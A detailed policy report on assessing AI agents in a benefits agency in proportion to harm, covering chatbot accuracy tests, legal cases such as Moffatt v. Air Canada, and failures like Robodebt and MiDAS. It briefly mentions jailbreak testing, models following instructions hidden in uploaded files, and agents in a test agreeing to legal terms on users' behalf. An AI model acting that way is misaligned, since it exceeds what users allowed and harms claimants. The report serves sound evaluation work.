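Suppose another month of testing would remove a fifth of any agent's errors. Testing the eligibility agent for that month would save households 6,000 weeks a year, while testing the information agent would save only 200. The best use of the next month can change as testing proceeds. Once the agency had found the eligibility agent's common faults, another month on that agent might remove very few errors, and the case-preparation agent could then be the better one to test.

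The error rates are the weakest part of the estimate, because the agency has to guess them before it tests anything. With an error rate of 0.2%, the eligibility agent's expected harm would be 6,000 weeks, the same as the case-preparation agent's. At 5%, it would be 150,000 weeks. The agency should try a low and a high figure for each agent and check whether the ranking stays the same.

The calculation can also show that an agent is in the wrong tier. If the information agent's typical error were misstating a deadline that the agency couldn't waive, a claimant might lose 26 weeks of benefit with each mistake and be unable to recover any of it. Expected harm would rise from 1,000 weeks to 13,000, more than twice the figure for the case-preparation agent. The agency should then either move the information agent up a tier or make it show a fixed, staff-approved answer to every question about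 deadlines.

### Steps for the three agents

Every agent gets the minimum assessment, and the table shows what the agency might do for each agent as a whole. The staff times, sample sizes and trial lengths are illustrative.

| Step | Information agent (lowest tier) | Case-preparation agent (middle tier) | Eligibility agent (top tier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 300 realistic questions, with extra ones on deadlines | 1,000 past claims, and a test of how caseworkers respond to false flags | 5,000 past claims, rare cases, deliberate attacks and the route to an appeal |
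| Reviewer | A caseworker outside the project team | One outside expert | Two outside experts who report separately |
| Consultation | An advice charity comments on sample answers | Caseworkers and claimants' organisations comment before launch | Claimants and their organisations comment during design and again before launch |
| Sign-off | Manager of the enquiry service | Director of benefits | Head of the agency |
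| Trial | Two weeks | Two months | Six months, starting with caseworkers making every real decision |
| Published | The notice and a summary of the tests | The assessment and a summary of the review | The assessment, both reviews and the agency's response |
| Staff time (illustrative) | 10 working days | 60 working days | 250 working days |

The three assessments would take 320 working days. Giving every agent the top tier's assessment would take 750 days, and most of the extra time would go to the information agent, where it would prevent the least harm.

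Real figures for staff time are scarce. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)* describes an early version of the questionnaire that had about 57 questions and took 35 minutes. That is 37 seconds a question, so the estimate is presumably for staff who already know the answers. At the same pace, the 106 questions in the current tool would take about an hour. Filling in the form is probably a small part of the total time, because peer review takes far longer. Canada's guide suggests allowing one to three months for it, as an example.

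### Is proportionality fair to each person?

OMB says agencies' risk management should be proportionate to the risk they expect from the AI's intended use. One reason is the shortage of people who can do a good review. If an agency can find only one suitable outside expert and each review takes two months, it can get six reviews a year. Using one on a meeting scheduler could delay an agent that affects people's income, or lead the agency to launch that agent with a weaker review.

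Delaying a launch can also harm people. Suppose the information agent would prompt 200 entitled people a month to claim. An extra three months of assessment would leave 600 people without that prompt, though some would find help elsewhere. The case for launching sooner is weaker for the eligibility agent, because an earlier launch would bring wrong refusals as well as faster payments.

Supporters of proportionality also worry that staff who fill in too many forms will pay less attention to them. Staff who answer 106 questions about every small tool may start copying old answers, then do the same for an agent that stops payments. This is plausible and could explain some of the odd answers in Canada's published assessments, but unclear questions or staff who didn't know the service well could explain them equally well.

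The main objection is that a right is owed to each person, whatever the average risk. Suppose the eligibility agent at the hardship fund with 50 claims a year makes the same errors as the large agency's. Its expected harm would be 50 × 0.01 × 40 × 0.75 = 15 weeks a year, far below the information agent's 1,000. On that basis the fund could justify a very light assessment. But an applicant it wrongly refused would lose just as much as one at the large agency, however few other people had applied.

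Administrative law already allows for some proportionality of a different kind. The earlier version of Canada's directive defined procedural fairness as a principle whose requirements increase with a decision's significance and its impact on rights and interests. A decision about someone's housing would therefore require more care than one about a parking permit, regardless of how many other people applied.

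Defenders of tiers can reply that everyone gets the minimum, and that the agency can add prohibitions that no score or deadline can override. For example, it might never let an agent refuse a claim if the claimant can't appeal the refusal to a person, or access the address of someone hiding from a violent former partner. Proportionality would then only decide how much work the agency does beyond these protections. Caseworkers make mistakes too, so rights can't require an agent that never errs. This makes the reply a good one, though limited.

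A minimum assessment for every agent has to be cheap, so it can't include the thousands of test cases needed to find a rare fault. Someone harmed by such a fault in a lightly assessed agent has had less protection because more testing would have cost too much. Bans work well against a specific action, such as issuing a refusal, but not against influence. A ban on refusing claims would stop the eligibility agent from doing so, but the case-preparation agent could still wrongly flag a claim and lead a caseworker to refuse it. A ban on influencing refusals would rule out almost any useful help with a claim.

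A minimum can also have gaps. M-25-21 calls its practices a minimum but allows waivers for operational reasons. Canada's draft guarantees a personal explanation of a refusal only at Level II and above, so a client refused at Level I would have to rely on other law to get one.

The agency can deal with much of this by making two separate decisions. The worst thing the agent is likely to do to one person should determine what the agency owes each person, such as an explanation, human review and an appeal. Expected harm can then determine how many further tests the agency runs. The hardship fund would owe its applicants the same explanation and appeal that the large agency owes, even if the fund tested its agent on fewer cases.

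This still leaves out people who never use those protections, such as those who give up on a claim after the information agent gives them a wrong answer. Their main protection is testing before launch, and agents in the lowest tier get the least testing.

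## Assessing an agent that only gives information

An agent in the lowest tier gets few tests, so the deployer has to choose them well. GOV.UK Chat, the UK government's chatbot, is a useful case because its developer, the Government Digital Service (GDS), has published a lot about how it tested the chatbot. GDS spent more than two years on prototypes and pilots, but the benefits agency has set aside ten working days for its information agent, so it needs to know which tests protect claimants most.

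### How GDS tested GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat searches about 100,000 pages of government guidance for passages related to a question. A language model then writes an answer from those passages, and the user gets links to the pages. According to DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record from October 2025, the tool takes no actions for users and does not make or assist decisions.

GDS tries to keep personal data out at several points. It excludes the kinds of web page likely to contain such data, rejects any question that includes a phone number, email address or card number, and checks the draft answer before the user sees it. The question filter matches formats, so it would stop an email address but probably not a sentence such as "I lost my job after my cancer treatment". GDS stores questions for 12 months, so some health details may well end up in its database.

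GDS tested the chatbot's accuracy by writing sample questions with ideal answers and using language models to grade its replies, while experts reviewed conversations by hand. GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six criteria, including keeping to the retrieved guidance, getting the facts right, leaving out nothing necessary and answering consistently. Scoring completeness separately from accuracy is sensible, because an accurate answer can still omit an exception that applies to the person asking.

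GDS also worked with the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests AI systems, on jailbreaking, which means tricking a chatbot into producing something inappropriate or harmful. The chatbot resisted these attacks well overall, but the testers warned that nobody could guarantee every attempt would fail. GDS detected 508 attempts by users during two public pilots and says its safeguards stopped them all, though there may have been others it didn't notice. When a chatbot can't open anyone's records, a successful jailbreak mostly affects the person who tried it and the government's reputation. The benefits agency could therefore reasonably spend a few hours testing such attacks and most of its ten days testing accuracy.

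#### The trial and the 2026 releases

GDS completed three reviews in September 2025: a data protection impact assessment, a review under the government's Secure by Design framework and an IT health check. It then tested the chatbot in the GOV.UK smartphone app, limiting the test to 2,000 users and four weeks. The reviews mainly concern privacy and security, so it was the accuracy tests and these limits that protected users against wrong answers. DSIT said the chatbot was beating industry standards for accuracy but gave no figure.

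GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) later reported that accuracy had risen from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. GDS counts an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published guidance, so many of the "inaccurate" answers were incomplete rather than false. In the app trial, 641 people asked 2,670 questions, and the chatbot answered 88% of those within its scope. If the 90% refers to those answers, about 79% of in-scope questions got an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90).

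GDS also reports that 73% of surveyed app users found the chatbot useful, but it analysed only 45 survey responses from the trial. Satisfaction is a poor measure of safety, because a user who gets a wrong answer in a clear and friendly form has no reason to complain.

The chatbot became available to all users of the app on 26 March 2026, without publicity, and GDS officially launched it in May. By then more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, and performance matched the pilot, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). At 90% accuracy, up to about 1,500 of those questions would have got an answer below the standard. Benefits were among the most popular topics. The app had 563,000 registered users in May, according to Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026). The quiet release therefore let GDS watch real use before a much larger group heard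 about the chatbot.

Outsiders soon found mistakes. In May, LITRG, a group that publishes tax guidance, asked the chatbot a series of common questions. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes a good answer about savings interest and a bad one about giving a house to a sister. The chatbot answered that there would be no capital gains tax on the gift, although tax law generally treats such a gift as if the house had been sold at market value.

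Another question was whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to give back their winter fuel payment. The chatbot began its answer with a confident no. But the charge depends on total income, so a person with a £33,000 pension and £3,000 from other sources would be over the £35,000 threshold. The chatbot later suggested checking the threshold, but anyone who read only the first sentence would miss this. LITRG's sample was small and it gave no score, so its test is weak evidence of the overall error rate, but it does show that a well-tested chatbot can still get a fairly ordinary question about money wrong.

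### How wrong answers harm people

#### New York's MyCity chatbot

In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot to give business owners trusted information from more than 2,000 city web pages. Reporters from The Markup and THE CITY asked it about housing, labour and consumer rules, and published their findings in March 2024. The chatbot had told them that employers could take a cut of workers' tips, shops could refuse cash and landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. All three answers were wrong, apart from rare exceptions for landlords.

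The people most at risk here were third parties rather than the chatbot's users. If an employer followed the advice on tips, workers would lose that money and might never learn that a chatbot was involved. The reporters documented the answers but not what businesses did with them, so nobody knows how many people were harmed.

The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that the city kept the chatbot online and added a notice warning visitors not to treat its responses as professional advice. When a reporter asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes. When reporters repeated a tenant lawyer's question about withholding rent, it gave them very different answers from the one the lawyer had received. The city later improved some answers and seemed to restrict what the chatbot would discuss.

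In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it was costing around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), almost two years after the reporters' first story. The chatbot could not correctly state the minimum wage, so a city official with a list of basic business rules could probably have found several of these errors in an afternoon.

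#### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The loss is easier to trace in a Canadian case about an airline's chatbot. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book flights to Toronto. The airline offers reduced bereavement fares, and its chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduction after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt paid full price, applied within a week and got no refund, because the airline didn't allow applications after travel.

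In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, awarded Moffatt C$650.88, the difference between what the two flights cost and what they should have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

The claim was for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that:

- Air Canada owed them a duty of care
- the information was untrue, inaccurate or misleading
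- the airline had been negligent in giving it
- Moffatt had reasonably relied on it
- the reliance had caused a loss

Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. It rejected the idea because the chatbot is part of the company's website, and the company is responsible for everything on the site.

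The airline also pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal replied that Air Canada hadn't explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. This is a problem for deployers that rely on links and warnings as their main safeguard. An agency that expects claimants to check every answer loses much of the benefit of offering a chatbot, even though GOV.UK Chat's links help careful readers and LITRG says taxpayers remain responsible for complying with tax rules.

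The decision is a limited guide for a public agency. The tribunal found a duty of care because Moffatt was a customer of a commercial service, and courts may treat free government information differently. Moffatt also had a screenshot of the answer. A benefits claimant without one might struggle to prove what the agent said, so the agent should let people save a dated copy of each conversation. The agency could also decide before launch to accept late claims, where the law allows, if the agent gave the wrong deadline. This would make some mistakes reversible at the agency's expense.

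#### Reliance among trained staff

Trained people follow wrong answers too. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits a test on SNAP food-assistance rules. Some saw no suggestions, while others saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot whose accuracy the researchers controlled. On easy questions, an incorrect suggestion cut the caseworkers' accuracy by two-thirds. Members of the public usually know less about the rules, so they may be even less likely to spot an error, but the experiment didn't test them.

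The same experiment also gives a reason to launch an imperfect chatbot. Caseworkers answered 49% of the difficult questions correctly without suggestions, 57% with suggestions from a poor chatbot (one that was right 53% to 73% of the time), and 76% with suggestions from the best ones. The benefits agency should therefore compare its agent with what people would otherwise do, such as searching the web or waiting on a busy helpline. Even if the agent improves average accuracy, it can still mislead someone who would have got the date right without it.

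### How accurately chatbots answer benefits questions

The most detailed recent measurement is Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, which tests general-purpose models on SNAP questions that clients might ask. Experts validated about seven criteria for each answer, such as stating the correct time limit or warning about an exception. As of 12 October 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5, met 76.9% of the criteria. An answer that gives the wrong deadline could still meet six of its seven criteria and score 86%, so 76.9% is not the share of answers that were fully correct.

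Vals AI's original study, from June 2026, also compared ways of using the models:

| Condition | Average share of criteria met |
|---|---|
| One answer, no web search | 28.2% |
| One answer, with web search | 32.7% |
| Conversation, no web search | 52.7% |
| Conversation, with web search | 58.4% |

Holding a conversation helped far more than searching the web, because the model could ask about the person's circumstances before answering. With LITRG's pension question, for example, one follow-up question about other income would have prevented the misleading start. But follow-up questions also draw out more personal information and move the agent closer to judging an individual case.

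The models did badly when an answer depended on a local office's procedures, a recent change in policy or several interacting rules. Some topics had very few questions (denials had only three), so the scores for those topics mean little. Vals AI concluded that general-purpose AI is not yet a reliable source of information about SNAP.

An agent that uses an agency's own guidance could do better than these models. The caseworker chatbot that inspired Gosciak and colleagues' experiment, built by the company Nava, scored 85% on their multiple-choice questions. That score isn't comparable with the models' results, because choosing the correct option is easier than writing a complete answer. Neither test measures how often an error would cause someone to lose a benefit.

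UK tests have found similar weaknesses. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models on synthetic questions drawn from a set of about 22,000 on UK government services. Accuracy varied a lot from answer to answer, and the models rarely declined to answer. In one example from the Open Data Institute, which led the work, a model told a pregnant woman she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it isn't available. That model was fairly small and lacked the retrieval system that GOV.UK Chat uses. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, based on ten weeks of repeated questions to leading chatbots, also found that the chatbots presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, and old figures as current.

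Models are improving. Guarino's *AI models are getting dramatically better at complex policy questions* describes a narrow test on SNAP's savings limits, in which newer models answered "maybe" and explained which states have a limit, rather than giving the wrong answer, a flat "no". The top score on Vals AI's benchmark rose by almost nine percentage points between June and October 2026. But Claude Opus 5.5 scored 70.6%, below Opus 5, so the agency can't assume that a newer version will answer benefits questions better. It should repeat its test before changing models.

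### A short assessment for the information agent

The benefits agency starts by listing the questions where a wrong answer could make someone lose money, miss a deadline or lose a legal right. Experienced caseworkers can name many of them, and the agency can find others in records of late claims and failed appeals. It should draw heavily on this list when choosing the 300 test questions. If 5% of the questions people ask are about deadlines, an agent could get every one of those wrong and still score 95% on a representative sample.

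A harmful error here means an answer that could lead a reasonable reader to lose something on the list. An answer that leaves out a minor detail doesn't count. The agency sets the pass marks before testing, so that nobody can lower them to suit the results:

| Questions about | What a wrong answer could cost | Number | Harmful errors allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlines and appeal rights | Months of benefit, or the right to appeal | 100 | 0 |
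| Who qualifies | A benefit the person never claims | 80 | 1 |
| Amounts, income to declare and repayments | A debt or a penalty | 60 | 1 |
| Matters the agent should pass to staff | Urgent help that arrives too late | 30 | 0 |
| Forms, offices and opening hours | A wasted journey | 30 | 2 |

The chatbots' failures suggest several ways to make the questions harder. Some questions should omit a fact that changes the answer, as the pension question did. Others should contain a mistake, such as "I know I have 60 days to appeal, so where do I send the form?" when the limit is 30. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* found that six commercial chatbots became much less accurate on news questions when the premise was slightly wrong. The set should also include questions about rules that have just changed and rules that differ between regions.

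Testers should ask each question twice, in different words, and grade the first sentence separately from the whole answer. At four minutes each, 600 answers would take 40 hours to grade, about five of the ten working days. A language model could grade faster, but Vals AI's best automated grader agreed with experts on only 80.6% of the criteria they checked. A caseworker should therefore grade at least the questions about deadlines, eligibility and money.

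If the agent fails, the team fixes the cause and tests again with new questions, because the old ones would only show that the team had corrected those answers. GDS avoids fixes aimed at single questions because its chatbot covers all of the government's published guidance. The benefits agency's agent covers far less, so the team can make an exception, such as fixed answers for the agency's few dozen deadlines.

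#### Refusing and handing over

The agent could avoid nearly all errors by refusing nearly all questions, so the test must also count unnecessary refusals. The agency might require the agent to answer at least 85% of the questions its guidance covers. GDS gives partial answers when the guidance is incomplete. A partial answer is often more helpful than a refusal, provided it makes clear what is missing.

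Some people, such as those who have an appeal deadline tomorrow or are about to lose their home, need to speak to a member of staff even if the guidance covers their question. GDS found that some users wanted to speak to an adviser with access to their information, which the chatbot didn't support during the pilots. The information agent should at least give a phone number, the opening hours and a short summary for the user to read out. Testers should also ring the number to check that someone answers, because sending a user to an unanswered line amounts to refusing to help them.

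#### Language, disability and personal data

An agent can pass in English and fail in another language. Stanford HAI found lower accuracy in Hindi than in the other languages it tested, a gap that was not visible in the high overall scores. The agency should translate at least the 100 questions on deadlines and appeals into each language it plans to offer, and have a fluent caseworker grade the answers. If it can't test a language, it should send speakers of that language to an interpreter. Leaving a language out also disadvantages the people who speak it. Rutgers' *Online Barriers to Food Assistance* reports that US states' SNAP websites rarely offer chatbots or help in Spanish.

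People who use screen readers, voice control or simplified text should try the agent before launch, because they may find problems that accuracy tests miss. For example, GOV.UK Chat took an average of 10.7 seconds to answer in the pilots, and a blind user needs to hear that an answer is still coming. The chatbot also launched only in a smartphone app, which excludes people without a suitable phone, although the guidance remains on the website.

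For personal data, the agency can copy GDS's filters and then test them with invented names, claim numbers and medical details written in ordinary sentences. Some personal data will still get through, but a short storage period and strict limits on who can read the conversations would reduce the harm.

#### What 300 questions can miss

A test of 100 deadline questions with no harmful errors is not enough to be reasonably confident that an agent's error rate is below 1%. An agent that gives a harmful answer to 1 in 100 deadline questions has a 37% chance of passing with no errors (0.99 to the power of 100). If 20,000 people a year asked about deadlines, it would mislead about 200 of them. For that confidence, the agency would need about 300 deadline questions with no harmful errors, as many as the whole test contains. This is the main reason to use fixed answers for deadlines, which staff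 can check completely.

A two-week trial would miss most of the harm from wrong answers, because it would come to light later, if at all. The agency could ask everyone who claims late why, with "I got the wrong date from the chatbot" as one of the options. It could also phone a small sample of users who agreed to a follow-up. Both would miss people who never claimed.

### When a light assessment is no longer enough

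The benefits agency should move the information agent up a tier if the agent gains access to personal case data. It could then reveal one claimant's details to another, and people would have more reason to trust what it told them. An answer that begins "Your claim shows..." sounds like an official decision, even if the agent has misread the file.

A personal verdict on eligibility should have the same effect, even if the agent can't access files. Axios reports that Florida lawmakers have provided for an AI system to check a user's eligibility for SNAP. A wrong "no" would probably put off more people than a wrong general answer. It is hard to keep an agent to general information. GDS says its chatbot doesn't attempt to give advice, yet the pension answer was a verdict on one person's payment. The agency should therefore test the agent with questions that invite a verdict, and reassess it if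 it regularly gives one.

An agent that fills in or sends forms also does more than give information. *How should AI agents help people manage benefits?*, by the benefits-app company Propel, describes three roles: assisters explain programmes and help prepare applications, preparers are liable for what they submit, and representatives act in the applicant's place. Propel suggests that AI agents start as assisters. That is reasonable for deciding who should be liable, but the assister role is too broad for a light assessment because it includes helping to prepare applications, and a wrong figure on a form can cut someone's benefit. When Propel tested leading agents on SNAP applications, they entered incorrect information and agreed to legal terms on the user's behalf.

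The agent can also become more dangerous without any change to its software. If the agency closed its helpline and local offices, claimants would have nowhere to check a doubtful answer. In CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026), officials say their new chatbot is not a replacement for helplines or for staff who speak to the public. The UK government hopes GOV.UK Chat will reduce demand on its helplines, and that is a fair aim as long as the lines stay open. Before cutting helpline staff because the chatbot seems to be working, a manager should have the agent reassessed as the only source of help for some claimants.

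## Assessing an agent that decides eligibility

The eligibility agent is high-risk under most of the legal tests because it can refuse a claim by itself. The benefits agency has set aside 250 working days, 5,000 past claims and a six-month trial for the assessment. It should start with the steps that take little work and could end the project, such as checking whether the law lets software decide these claims. If the law doesn't allow this, the agency has no need to measure the agent's accuracy.

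Detailed records of three public systems show what such an assessment can catch. Michigan's MiDAS issued fraud accusations against unemployed people, Australia's Robodebt issued demands that people repay benefits, and Amsterdam's Smart Check selected welfare applications for investigation. None was a language-model agent. MiDAS used logic trees, according to the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). Robodebt ran a simple calculation on tax records, and Smart Check was a statistical model with 15 inputs.

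Their lessons about law, testing, appeals and repayment carry over, because a wrongly refused claimant has the same problem whatever software made the decision. A language model can also fail in ways of its own, such as misreading a document, deciding the same case differently on a second run or following instructions hidden in an uploaded file.

### Legal authority

The agency's lawyers have to state in writing whether the law lets software make this decision and whether each rule the agent will apply matches the law. If a statute requires an officer to be satisfied of something, a person may have to make the decision. The US health department (HHS, 2024) warned state and local governments that laws governing some benefit programmes may prohibit particular uses of AI.

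Robodebt failed on the second question. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government took people's income from tax records, divided it evenly across the fortnights in a period, and compared the result with what they had reported for each fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging gives them an income of A$500 every fortnight, so they seem to have hidden income when they truthfully reported none. If people couldn't explain the difference, the government recorded a debt.

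The government later admitted that debts based only on averaging had no proper legal basis. It had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that the Department of Social Services received legal advice against averaging in November 2014, before the scheme began. A tribunal rejected the method many times while the scheme was running.

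A test of the software's arithmetic would have missed all this. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that every new policy proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, with any legal advice attached, and that senior officials be told of important tribunal rulings. In its *Government Response* (2023), the Australian Government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle, and promised a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. The benefits agency can apply the same ideas on a small scale by having a lawyer approve each of the agent's rules and suspending any rule that a tribunal rejects.

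### Fixed rules or a language model

Too many officials work out how to use AI before they decide whether to use it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026). For the eligibility agent, the main alternative is an ordinary program that applies fixed rules. Many conditions for a benefit are arithmetic, such as whether someone's savings are below a limit. A program gives the same result every time, and staff can test it on both sides of each limit and explain a refusal by citing the rule and the figure that failed it. A language model is more useful for reading payslips and tenancy agreements, which arrive in hundreds of formats.

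The agency could have the model read the documents and enter the figures, a program apply the rules, and a caseworker decide anything that needs judgement, such as whether two people live as a couple. Testers could then measure reading errors separately. If each claim needs five figures and the model reads each one correctly 99.8% of the time, about 1% of claims (1 − 0.998⁵) would contain a wrong figure. At 100,000 claims a year, that is about 1,000 claims, though many of the errors would be too small to change the decision.

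Fixed rules can also do a lot of harm. MiDAS had a rule that counted failure to return a questionnaire as fraud, and the software applied it consistently.

#### Experiments on language models

Experiments so far somewhat support not letting the model make the final decision. The closest evidence on accuracy is Vals AI's food-assistance benchmark, where even the best model missed almost a quarter of the criteria. The benchmark grades advice, so it is only a rough guide to how often an agent would decide a claim correctly.

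Consistency is a separate problem. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) gave leading models 500 questions drawn from real court cases and asked which side should win. When a question was repeated, the models sometimes chose the other side, even with the randomness setting at zero. These were hard legal questions, and most benefit claims are easier.

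Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims a year, and 2% come from entitled people whom the agent refuses on one run in ten. The agent would wrongly refuse about 200 people a year (100,000 × 0.02 × 0.1), and testing each claim once would miss the problem in about nine in ten of those claims. The agency should run several hundred claims ten times each and count how many get different decisions on different runs. Running 300 claims ten times each covers only 300 people's circumstances, so it shouldn't be counted as a test of 3,000 claims.

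Hiring experiments have found differences between groups, but not always in the same direction. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025), five models scored about 361,000 randomised CVs. Women scored higher than similarly qualified men, while Black men scored lower. At a given cutoff, the gaps would change a candidate's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

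In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested how models decide whether to offer a job candidate an interview. Simple instructions to avoid bias worked in plain tests but failed once the prompt included realistic details, such as a description of the company and an order to accept only the top 10%. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

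The two experiments had conflicting results for Black men, and both used models that are now old, so they don't help much in predicting what the benefits agency's agent would do. They do suggest that the agency should test the agent with the exact prompt and documents it will use after launch, since a few extra sentences can bring a bias back.

### Replaying past claims

In a replay, the agent decides past claims and testers compare its decisions with the correct ones. The agency draws 5,000 claims at random from the past year, removes the caseworkers' decisions and notes, and gives the agent the rules in force at the time. The documents stay as claimants sent them, including blurred photographs. The agency must exclude any claim that the team used while writing the agent's instructions. Staff should choose claims involving rare situations by hand for a separate set, and keep those results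 out of the overall error rate.

If the agent is scored against caseworkers' decisions, the obvious answer key, it will lose marks wherever it corrects a caseworker's mistake. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or changed 41% of the Michigan unemployment agency's decisions that came before them, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The error rate across all its decisions was probably lower, because people are more likely to appeal a bad decision and hearings often bring out new facts. But if someone did not appeal a wrong refusal, their file may contain no sign of the mistake.

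Amsterdam had a similar problem because it trained Smart Check on past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that the label "investigation worthy" was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases had that label, although staff using the old process flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients.

Experienced caseworkers should therefore decide the test claims without seeing the earlier decision or the agent's. At 20 minutes each, 5,000 claims would take about 220 working days, nearly the whole budget. But wrongful refusals can only be among the claims the agent refuses, so if it refuses 1,500, checking just those would take about 67 days and should find nearly all the wrongful refusals in the sample. Checking 300 of the approvals would take another 13 days. A second caseworker should read every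 claim on which the first disagrees with the agent.

### How many claims to test

Even if the caseworkers find no wrongful refusals, the agent may still make some. By the rule of three, if there are no errors in *n* randomly chosen cases, the agency can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*.

The rule comes from asking how bad an agent could be and still pass. An agent with error rate *p* gets through *n* cases without a mistake with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. That probability falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. The same reasoning gives a higher limit when the test does find errors:

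| Claims tested | Wrongful refusals found | Upper limit on the true rate | People a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.16% | 160 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 0.095% | 95 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.21% | 210 |

An agent that makes no mistakes on 300 test claims could still wrongly refuse 1,000 claims a year. Supporting an error rate of no more than 0.1% takes about 3,000 test claims with no mistakes. The agency's 5,000 claims would support that rate if the agent made no more than one mistake.

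These rates are shares of all claims. If 70% of claimants are entitled, a sample of 300 contains only 210 people whom the agent could wrongly refuse, so the limit for entitled people is about 1.4%. These limits also hold only if future claims resemble the tested ones. After the benefit rules change, even a very large replay may be a poor guide to the agent's error rate.

### Different kinds of error

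A single accuracy figure is the same whether the agent wrongly refuses 1,000 claims or wrongly grants 1,000. The agency needs a separate limit for each type of error, because it can easily reduce one by increasing the other. An agent that refuses every doubtful claim will rarely pay the wrong person, but it will refuse many people who are entitled to payment.

Referring doubtful claims to a caseworker can reduce both kinds of error. But if the agent referred 20% of claims, staff would have 20,000 a year to decide, and those claimants might wait longer. Testers should record how many claims the agent refers and how long those claimants wait.

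MiDAS also made it important to distinguish findings that a computer makes alone from those that also go to a person. Michigan reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 that nobody had appealed. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the computer had decided by itself and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator, or about 70% overall. The better-known figure of 93% comes from an earlier review, in which 20,965 of 22,427 findings turned out not to be fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The later review is the better guide to the whole period because it covered far more cases.

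In most of the reversed cases, the Michigan Talent Investment Agency found that the person had been overpaid but hadn't intended to commit fraud. Checking only whether MiDAS had found an overpayment would therefore have made it look fairly accurate and missed its errors about intent. The claimants who sued said the fraud penalty was four times the overpayment, so a person who had been overpaid $2,000 could face a demand for $10,000.

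The agency should check each finding that has its own consequence, such as the amount of an award, its start date and whether someone gave false information. Even a small test would have helped with MiDAS, because at a 70% error rate, an investigator who checked 20 of its fraud findings by hand would have found about 14 errors.

### Differences between groups

An overall rate of wrongful refusals can hide a higher rate in one group. If 4% of claimants have no fixed address, the 5,000 claims include about 200 of them. Even if the agent wrongly refused none of those 200, the group's true rate could be as high as 1.5%. Each group needs its own sample, with about 300 claims to support a finding that its rate is below 1% and about 3,000 to support a finding that it is below 0.1%.

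Detecting a difference between two groups takes many claims too. If the agent wrongly refuses 1% of one group and 2% of another, the agency needs about 2,300 claims from each for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. It can't do this for every group, so it should pick a few where it has reason to expect more wrong refusals, such as people with foreign documents, and draw extra claims from them.

The agency also has to decide what counts as equal treatment. Lighthouse Reports compared four measures for the first version of Smart Check:

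| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who didn't need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of the flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the fourth, since its flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be mistakes. When the groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, reducing the gap on one measure can widen it on another. Amsterdam chose the second measure, to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly.

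The best measure for the eligibility agent is probably the share of entitled people it refuses in each group, since each of them is owed the benefit. Claimants may disagree. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems* (2026) notes that scholars want the people a system affects to help choose the measure. The agency already plans to consult claimants during design, so it can ask them then which measure they prefer.

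Many agencies hold no data on ethnicity or disability. They can instead copy a claim, change only the name or nationality, and run both versions through the agent, much as the hiring experiments did. This would catch an agent that reacts to a name, but not one that misreads foreign payslips more often than local ones.

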